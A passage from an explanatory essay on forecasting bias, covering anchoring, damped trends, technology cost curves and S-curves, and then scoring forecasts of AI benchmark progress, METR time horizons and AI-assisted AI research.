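Another objection is that the experiments judge guesses against a curve that keeps growing at the same rate, which may be the wrong standard. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all of the real processes in question have a limited carrying capacity (the most that the environment can support), so a logistic curve may be a better guide to the long run. Participants who guess low may be sensibly allowing for that limit. This explanation doesn't apply to the coronavirus guesses, because those cases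 had already happened.

Official forecasters can calculate compound growth, but they may still intuitively underestimate it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, cites findings that this bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. The bias could enter an official forecast when someone finds a correctly calculated figure absurd and tightens a limit in the model until the result looks reasonable. I know of no study that has shown a forecasting body doing this.

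### Anchoring among professional forecasters

Anchoring means starting from a salient number and adjusting too little away from it. Two economists at the US Federal Reserve looked for it in professional forecasts of monthly statistics such as retail sales and consumer confidence. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, fitted this line to survey forecasts from the early 1990s to 2006:

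outcome − forecast = *a* + *γ* × (forecast − recent value) + a random error

Suppose last month's figure was 100 and the evidence points to 110. A forecaster who puts 40% of the weight on last month's figure will publish 106. On average the outcome will be 110, which is 4 above the forecast, while the forecast is 6 above last month's figure. The ratio of the first gap to the second, *γ*, is 0.67. It would be zero if the forecaster did not anchor on last month's figure.

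Campbell and Sharpe found a significantly positive *γ* in eight of ten series. For consumer confidence it was 0.71, which implies that forecasters put about 40% of the weight on the previous month. For retail sales it was 0.25, or about 20% of the weight. Bond prices did not react to the predictable part of the errors, so traders seem to have corrected for it already. Campbell and Sharpe noted that the bias need not be an error in judgement, since forecasters might have professional reasons to stay close to a familiar number.

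Hess and Orbe (2011), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, called the anchoring finding a statistical artefact. They repeated the test on 23 series and found many significant coefficients. They then corrected each month's forecast for the apparent anchoring, using only the data available at the time. If anchoring were a real and stable flaw, the corrections should have made the forecasts more accurate. They significantly improved accuracy for two series and significantly reduced it for another two.

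Hess and Orbe argue that forecasters know more than the history of one series, and that this extra knowledge wrongly shows up in the test as bias. I find this less convincing than the failed correction. If forecasters fully used everything they knew, their errors could not be predicted from their own forecasts, and *γ* would be zero. In Hess and Orbe's formula, extra knowledge raises *γ* mainly when forecasters adjust by less than outcomes move, which is also a kind of excessive caution. But the failed correction matters more to a planner, because correcting a bias is only worthwhile if it improves the next forecast.

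Staying close to an earlier forecast can also be sensible. Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that forecasters in surveys appear to anchor on the last median forecast. That median pools what many people know, so it is a reasonable starting point for an uncertain forecaster.

All this evidence concerns economic surveys, and the two anchoring tests covered forecasts of the next monthly release. It shows that professionals may keep their forecasts too close to a recent value, but it is weak evidence about twenty-year forecasts of solar power or births.

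### What damping can't explain

Damping slows a trend without reversing it. A common formula for a damped forecast multiplies the latest yearly change by a shrinking factor:

forecast change after *h* years = latest change × (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*h*)

The damping factor *φ* lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is never negative and the forecast never moves against the trend. When the invented country's fertility rate is 1.25 and falling by 0.05 a year, a *φ* of 0.8 gives a forecast of 1.12 for five years later. The strongest possible damping (*φ* = 0) gives 1.25. The mean-reverting model forecast 1.45, which was 0.45 too high. Damping could account for at most 0.25 of that error, so at least 0.20 must have another cause.

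The same arithmetic limits how much the damping seen in laboratory studies can explain in real forecasts. Damping could explain most of the error in the UN's 2002 forecast for South Korea, which came from failing to continue the decline. It can't explain why that forecast rose, why CBO forecast in 2013 that interest rates would rise, or why oil output was forecast to decline.

Solar power is the closest fit, because completely damping a trend produces a flat line. In the straight-line experiment, people's forecasts were far from flat, keeping almost 80% of even the steepest slope when the data were noisy. Forecasts in the experiments on exponential growth were much closer to flat. An analyst's intuition could therefore have helped to make a forecast of flat installations look plausible, although a cap in the model would produce the same line.

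Judgement can produce a reversal if the forecaster anchors on an old average instead of the latest value. Suppose a birth rate has fallen to 1.2, the trend points to 1.1 next, and the forecaster remembers a normal rate of 1.8. If she gives the remembered rate 20% of the weight, she forecasts a slight rise to 1.24. Any weight above about 14% would produce a rise. Anchoring on the latest value could not, because the forecast would always lie between 1.1 and 1.2. Campbell and Sharpe mention a long-run average as a possible anchor, but their tests used only the last one to three months.

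### Telling the causes apart

A forecaster's anchoring on an old average and a model's built-in long-run level have the same effect on a forecast, so a chart of past forecasts can't separate them. Separating them requires the organisation's internal records, above all the model's output before anyone adjusted it. The next best option is to rerun an old model. When Ciganda and colleagues reran the UN's fertility model, it still produced the East Asian recoveries, which points to the model as the cause, although people had used their judgement to choose its long-run level. The past data must also be part of the cause, since models without a fixed level made the same mistake.

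Several causes can operate at once, and assumption drag can prolong any of them. An auditor can check for assumption drag by noting when each core assumption last changed and how the data have changed since. The table covers the case in which the trend continues throughout.

| Cause | What it predicts about the errors | Evidence that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: current-policy baseline | The forecast bends when a law expires, and the bend moves when the legislature renews the law | Rerunning the old forecast with the later law removes most of the error |
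| Rule: forecast tied to a target | Every vintage ends at or near the target | The end point moves when the target changes |
| Model: fixed long-run level | Every vintage heads for the same number, and faster if it starts further away. Errors can exceed those of a no-change forecast | The forecast turns even on invented data without a turn, and changing the level moves it |
| Model: fixed ceiling | Every vintage flattens at the same level until the data pass it | Raising the ceiling lets the forecast keep growing |
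| Model: cap on growth | The bend comes in the first year, and the percentage error at a given horizon is similar in every vintage | Loosening the cap removes the bend |
| Model: only known projects counted | Forecasts are accurate for a few years, then too low. The peak stays about the same number of years ahead | Projects missing from the old lists supplied most of the later output |
| Judgement: damping, or anchoring on the latest value | The forecast moves in the right direction but too slowly. Errors are no larger than those of a no-change forecast | The model's unadjusted output follows the trend more closely than the published forecast |
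| Judgement: anchoring on an old average | The same pattern as a fixed long-run level | The unadjusted output continues the trend, but the published forecast turns |

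## When it is right to forecast a slowdown

Most trends weaken eventually, so a forecaster who always extends them will sometimes be badly wrong, as Britain's traffic forecasters were when driving levelled off. Damping, which gradually flattens a trend without predicting a reversal, is more cautious and has a good record in forecasting competitions. But it would probably have done worse than extending the trend on the long, steady declines in technology costs.

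### Damped trends

In the 1980s, Everette Gardner was forecasting demand for spare parts at the US Navy and worried about ordering too many. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) added the damping factor *φ* from the previous section to a common method of extending a straight line. Each period's forecast gain is *φ* times the previous period's gain.

If a series grows by 10 a period and the damping factor *φ* is 0.9, the forecast gains over the next five periods are 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9. They add up to 36.9, compared with 50 without damping. The total gain never exceeds 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 90, no matter how many periods the forecast covers. If *φ* is 1, the forecast simply continues the trend.

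Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, interprets *φ*/(1 − *φ*) as the average number of periods before the trend changes. When *φ* is 0.9, that average is nine periods, and growth of 10 per period over nine periods adds up to 90, the same as the cap. A damped forecast is therefore the average outcome if the trend has a 10% chance of stopping permanently before each period.

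This makes a cautious forecaster's record harder to judge. In the example, the trend has a 66% chance of lasting at least four of the five periods, which produces a gain of 40 or 50. A forecast of 36.9 is therefore right on average but too low about two-thirds of the time. While a long trend lasts, each new forecast will be too low. A fair test of damping therefore needs to include some trends that stopped.

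The M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis organised, come close to that. Each method forecasts the withheld final values of many real series, such as company sales, economic statistics and population figures. Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series from the first competition. The table gives the average size of the error.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight-line trend |
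|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 (monthly series only) | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 (monthly series only) | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The median errors were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%, so damping helped largely by avoiding some very bad forecasts. It also helped less where trends were strong. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The method damped only about a fifth of those and was about as accurate as a straight line. A rival commercial system damped every series, a strategy Gardner and McKenzie called "overly conservative", and its forecasts fell well below the data when the trend was strong.

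In the third competition, with 3,003 series, a method called Theta beat the damped trend. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, reanalysed 998 of the longer monthly series and found the damped trend the most accurate of the methods they compared, which did not include Theta. These results are impressive, but the longest forecasts covered 18 months for monthly series and six years for yearly ones, while official forecasts of births or energy often extend decades ahead.

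### The argument for conservative forecasts

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) make a much broader case for caution in *Golden rule of forecasting*. They started from the idea that an uncertain forecaster should predict less change, but dropped it because the evidence sometimes points to a large change. Their rule is that a forecast should be consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derive 28 guidelines from it and count 102 of 105 papers in support. In eight papers on variable or unstable trends, damping the trend cut errors by 12% on average.

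Under this definition, damping a trend can itself break the rule. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, by which computer performance doubles roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century, so they thought nobody should forecast that the trend would weaken without strong evidence that its causes had changed.

When known causes push against a series' recent trend, they also recommend ignoring the trend and forecasting no change, which reduced errors by about 31% in tests. They accept that a strong cause, such as new regulation, can reverse a trend, but the tests support only forecasting no change. A demographer who thought that family policy would soon raise birth rates could have used this result to justify a level forecast, but not a forecast of recovery.

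The journal published four replies. Gardner agreed about erratic series but preferred to let a statistical model set the damping, because forecasters can't reliably detect a change in causes as it happens. He added that a lasting change at first looks like a short-term departure from the long-term trend, so pulling the forecast back towards that trend, as one guideline advises, will produce a forecast of too much growth. Fildes and Petropoulos accepted the rule for the average situation but showed that choosing a method to suit the data could do substantially better. Paul Goodwin, in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015), thought the word "conservative" might mislead people, and Soyer and Hogarth, in *The golden rule of forecasting* (2015), raised the problem of highly improbable events. Green, Armstrong and Graefe, in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*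 (2015), answered that the critics had not challenged the logic or the evidence, and that forecasters should adopt the rule without waiting for more research.

The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as known. Armstrong and colleagues use it against the UN climate panel's forecasts of dangerous warming, which they judged to break 72 of 89 forecasting principles. But those forecasts rest on well-established physics, and the world has kept warming. The narrower finding, that damping helps when a trend is erratic, has much better support than the general rule.

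### Damping a growth rate

The competition method damps a trend measured in units per period. If a quantity grows by a percentage each period, a forecaster can instead damp the growth rate by applying the same formula to the logarithm of the series. Solar power in 2010 is a good test. Annual installations had grown tenfold in six years, to 10 GW, and they reached 100 GW in 2019.

| Forecast for 2019, made in 2010 | GW | Signed error |
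|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | −90% |
| Growth rate damped, *φ* = 0.8 | 38 | −62% |
| Growth rate damped, *φ* = 0.9 | 83 | −17% |
| Growth rate damped, *φ* = 0.95 | 148 | +48% |
| Growth rate continued | 316 | +216% |

Nobody in 2010 could have known that 0.9 was a good value for *φ*, and small changes in *φ* make a large difference over nine years. But all three damped forecasts were more accurate than forecasting either no change or full continuation. The IEA could have been cautious about solar growth and still made a much more accurate forecast than it did.

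### Technology costs

Costs have followed steadier trends than installations. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These include transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, though 39 of them are chemicals or metals. Their model is a steady change in the logarithm of cost, plus random shocks:

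log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + a random shock

Here *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The forecast starts from the latest cost and adds *μ* for each year ahead. Shocks accumulate, because each year's cost is the starting point for the next. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error *h* years ahead is roughly

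*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The *h* term comes from future shocks. The *h*²/*m* term comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which adds to the error with every year ahead. The table gives the square root of this formula, which is the typical error, when *K* is 0.10.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
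| 5 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

These are errors in the logarithm of the cost. An error of 0.25 means the cost turns out about 28% above the forecast or 22% below it, and an error of 1.00 means it is too high or too low by a factor of 2.7.

Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only five yearly changes for each. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because unusually fast years tend to follow fast years, and slow years slow ones. They widened their error ranges to allow for this. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but further out, progress was slightly slower than forecast. So a forecaster who damped these trends would probably have been too pessimistic for the first decade, though a little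 damping might have helped after that.

The selection of technologies makes forecasts that a trend will continue look somewhat more accurate than they were. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, and they made that choice after looking at the whole history of each. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave nuclear power out.

Solar module costs since 2013 test the model on data that were not used to fit it. Modules cost $0.82 per watt that year and had been getting about 10% cheaper annually, so the trend forecast for 2023 was $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the actual 2023 cost at about $0.26 in 2020 prices, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 prices. The trend forecast was almost 30% too high. A forecast with a *φ* of 0.9 would have been $0.46, about twice the actual cost.

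### Costs that stop falling, and growth that has to slow

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a slowdown in wind power's cost decline by extending existing trends. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. Suppose a project costs 100, half of it for turbines. If only the turbine half falls by 4% a year, the total falls by 2% in the first year. After three decades, the total has reached 65 and is falling by only 0.9% a year.

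On this basis they expect electricity from wind to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to go below about $35. For solar, module costs and other construction costs have both fallen by about 12% a year, so they expect the cost of electricity to keep falling, to about $8 in 2050. The wind forecast would be wrong if builders found a way to cut the other construction costs. But the forecasters give a reason for the slowdown that anyone can check against new data.

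Falling costs don't guarantee that installations will grow, as the drop in solar installations in 2026 showed. Slower growth in production can also slow the fall in costs. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20% and cumulative production grows 25% a year, costs fall 6.9% a year. If that growth slows to 10%, they fall only 3.0% a year.

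*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested this relationship on 51 products and technologies. The relationship forecast costs about as well as a simple time trend did, because cumulative production had mostly grown at a steady rate. However, the test took future production as known, so a good record at forecasting costs is not evidence that anyone can forecast production.

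Solar and wind installations can't keep growing at their recent rate for long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at that rate the two would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. But that limit is no reason to expect the slowdown in any particular earlier year. When they switch to Wright's law and use slower growth paths from energy scenarios that Way and colleagues published in 2022, the forecast cost of solar in 2050 rises from $8 to between $12 and $15, so solar power would still be very cheap even if installations slowed a lot.

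### Simple and complex forecasts of fertility

Demographers have made a similar comparison for completed fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. For women now aged 30, part of that number is still unknown. In *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä compared 20 methods of forecasting the rest, using 1,096 birth cohorts from 29 countries. According to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2018), they tested 162 variants.

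Only four methods consistently beat the benchmark of freezing the birth rate at each age at its latest value. Two were simple extrapolations. The other two were Bayesian models, which needed far more data and computing power but were not consistently more accurate than the extrapolations. Only two methods gave uncertainty ranges that were not much too narrow.

*Projecting the Contribution of Assisted Reproductive Technology to Completed Cohort Fertility* describes the simple method that came out as the most accurate. It extends the trend of the past five years for another five years and then freezes the rates. If births per 1,000 women aged 35 rose from 50 to 55 in the past five years, the forecast rises to 60 and stays there. This is damping of an abrupt kind, with a full trend for five years and none afterwards. It can also forecast a recovery when women are having children later, but only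 as far as rates at older ages are already rising. (Myrskylä helped to devise this method as well as to test it.)

The task is easier than the UN's, since many of the women have already had most of their children. The result also doesn't mean that five years of data are enough for a long forecast. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study in which a model predicted a rise in fertility when fitted to five years of data, but a fall when fitted to 30.

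### Why the start of an S-curve doesn't reveal its ceiling

Forecasters often defend a predicted slowdown by saying that growth follows an S-shaped curve. This may well be true, but early data barely help to locate the curve's ceiling, as with the logistic equation in the previous section. The table shows how widely forecasts can differ between three logistic curves and one curve with no ceiling, all of which start at 1 and reach 10 in year 10.

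| Year | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 23 | 27 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 38 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 30 | 49 | 93 | 507 | 1,000 |

Over the first ten years the four curves are never more than 6% apart, which is too close to tell them apart with most real data. By year 30 the highest curve is about 20 times the lowest. Yearly gains start to shrink in about year 16 if the ceiling is 50, year 19 if it is 100, and year 30 if it is 1,000.

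An analyst needs evidence about a trend's ceiling from outside the trend data. Some limits are firm, such as the number of households that could buy a product or the total energy the world uses. Others, such as the total amount of recoverable oil, are estimates that can change as technology improves. Without such evidence, an analyst who knows that a curve must bend still knows very little about whether it will bend within the next five years.

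### A procedure for choosing the forecast

The following steps put this evidence in an order that a forecaster can use, or that a reader can apply to someone else's forecast.

1. Decide whether the series has been changing by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage, and use the longest history that is comparable throughout. If its parts have behaved differently, as with wind costs, forecast each part separately.
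2. Continue the trend if it has been steady, its known causes still operate and no outside limit falls within the forecast period. Publish an error range that widens with the horizon, and widen it further if the history is short.
3. Damp the trend if it has been erratic, or if its causes are likely to weaken at some unknown time. Estimate *φ* from many past trends, including those that ended. Then convert it into years with *φ*/(1 − *φ*) and ask whether the answer is believable. A yearly *φ* of 0.5 implies that the trend will last one more year on average, and a flat line implies that it is already over.
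4. If known causes now push against the trend but their strength is unclear, forecast no change.
5. Forecast a reversal only with a cause, a date and a size. The cause should be something new, since the trend has already survived the old obstacles. The date should come from an event such as a law taking effect, so that it doesn't move later with each edition. (An expiry date in a law is weak evidence if the legislature usually renews that law.) The size should come from a calculation showing that the cause can outweigh whatever has been driving the trend.
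6. If the cause is convincing but the date isn't, state the chance of a turn in each year. Show what happens with and without the turn as well as the average, because the average may describe neither outcome well.
7. Record in advance what the data should show by when if the turn is coming. If the date passes and the trend continues, remove the turn from the next edition unless new evidence supports a later date.

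## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

No official body has forecast AI progress for long enough to have a record like the UN's on births or the IEA's on solar power. The main international assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments back. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. It reviews research on AI capabilities, and its discussion of the future mostly describes several possible paths instead of one central forecast. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a paper in 2026 with four scenarios for AI up to 2030, all of which it considers plausible. Progress stalls in one, slows in another, continues in the third and speeds up in the fourth. That may be a fair reading of the evidence, but nobody can score it as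 a forecast, because almost any outcome will match one of the four. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mainly publishes measurements and past trends.

AI companies do give dates, though usually for things that are hard to define. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026, but people could disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

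The companies also make more precise forecasts, but keep them private. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data that included forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The forecasts that outsiders can score come mostly from surveys, panels and individuals.

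### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. Some questions were about three tests of language models and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts gave a probability of about 25% to the results that later occurred, and the superforecasters gave about 10%. The experts put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 9%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

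The institute also runs a standing panel on AI, which the writer Benjamin Todd joined in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test.

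| Forecast | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
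| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the panel's typical forecast was even further off than his. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Overall, he found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less.

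The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

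A median of 2054 still puts half the probability on earlier dates, and answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey from the same series, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of all jobs. The exact year 2054 therefore means little, but an error of 28 years is hard to explain by wording alone.

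The misses since 2025 are not independent, because better reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and probably revenue too. One surprise therefore accounts for several rows of the table. The 2022 tournament is more valuable evidence because its participants made the same mistake three years earlier, about different models.

### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Forecasts for 2025 did much better. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast five test scores. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores below include gains from OpenAI's o3 model.

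| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

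The forecasts still tended to be too low, but all five were more accurate than a forecast of no change, four of them by a wide margin. The advantage was small for SWE-bench, because predicting that the score would stay at 71.7% would have been only 9.2 points too low.

The respondents were unusual. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. In early 2025 their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of the year. Todd, who considered himself bullish, later predicted only 32% for a year after that. Forecasts evidently depend a great deal on who makes them, although the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

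The same people did worse outside the tests. They forecast $16 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap. Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still 37% too low. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

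Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. AI can improve rapidly on tests while having little effect on the whole economy, at least for a few years.

Company leaders were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in its own company, Tom's Hardware reported. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was also early. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, so developments it placed a year ahead took roughly 13 to 17 months. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting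 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### METR's trend and its limits

The most widely used AI trend is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart of this trend a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, so official assessments of AI rely partly on one nonprofit's measurements.

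METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks difficult enough to take skilled people two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

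Successive estimates of the trend have become steeper:

| Source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR (2026), for 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, for the first part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* | 3.6 months | 10 times |

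METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its old tasks. Kinniment and colleagues at METR had to add new, harder tasks, on which public models now reach up to 27 hours. The long tasks were also a weak basis for measurement, because in January 2026 METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling every 3.6 months, however, that would bring a given level forward or back by only about four months. The more serious doubt is whether METR used stronger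 people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too. The blogger lacked the data to test this.

The tasks are mostly self-contained, with answers that a computer can check, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. In November it reported that models did poorly on tasks that need judgement. Its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results don't show progress slowing, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well.

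In January 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that seven weeks later a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she raised her year-end estimate to over 100.

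The revision now looks like an overcorrection. If November's figure of 27 hours keeps growing at the latest pace, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, above her first median but far below 100. The comparison is rough because her forecasts were for tasks like those in the old set, and the new tasks are harder. METR may never be able to score the forecast exactly as she made it. Her evidence in March was also thin, since the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.

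### Underestimating speed and forecasting a slowdown

A forecast can be too low without predicting a slowdown. It predicts one only if it implies slower growth than the rate when it was made. If a quantity has doubled every seven months for years and then speeds up, people who had already extended the seven-month trend failed to foresee the change. Anyone who still forecasts a seven-month doubling time after a year of faster growth is predicting a slowdown.

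Todd's forecasts were between these cases. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older one, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. Suppose the doubling time is seven months on the old trend and four months on the new one. The table shows what each implies over 16 months.

| Forecast | Growth over 16 months | Error if the fast trend continues |
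|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 4.9 times | −70% |
| Halfway, in doublings | 8.8 times | −45% |
| New trend | 16 times | 0 |

The halfway forecast implies that the doubling time lengthens immediately from the latest four months to five, though the quantity still grows almost ninefold. It assumes that the growth rate will revert toward its mean. That was a defensible assumption after one year of faster growth, and Todd says he had stopped making it by the end of 2025. He would have repeated the IEA's mistake with solar power only if he had kept predicting the same slowdown year after year while growth stayed fast.

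Cotra's January forecast was similar. It rose from 5 hours to 24 in the 13 months after the model's release, which requires a doubling roughly every six months, whereas the doubling time in 2025 had been about four and a half months. At the 2025 pace, the figure would have reached about 39 hours, close to her 80th percentile. She had noticed the faster trend and given it some weight, but her central forecast was much closer to the older, slower one.

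Todd also misread percentage scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and not one from 10% to 12%. Forecasters can allow for this by working in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For FrontierMath, however, the result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting score, around the end of 2024 | Growth in the odds during 2025 | Score for September 2026 if that growth continued |
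|---|---|---|
| 24% (with o3) | 2.2 times | 55% |
| 2% (before o3) | 34 times | 91% |

The actual score was 94%. Although the two starting scores are only weeks apart, extending the trend from one gives an almost perfect forecast, while extending it from the other gives a forecast 39 points too low. A single year's change in one test is too short a history to extend with any confidence.

Forecasters have also predicted a slowdown and given a cause for it. In early 2026, some argued that AI progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. Laboratories had been increasing their spending on it very quickly from a low base, which they can't keep doing once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets. By November 2026, METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown. The reasoning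 is sound but incomplete. It gives only a rough date and leaves open how large the slowdown would be and what would happen if laboratories found another way to improve their models.

Some forecasts have also erred by expecting very rapid progress too soon. Before August 2025, Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

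### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Progress could accelerate if AI systems help to build better AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

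Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can only partly check the main published measure, an index of test scores. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a one-generation jump and no other change in pace, and that the case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models.

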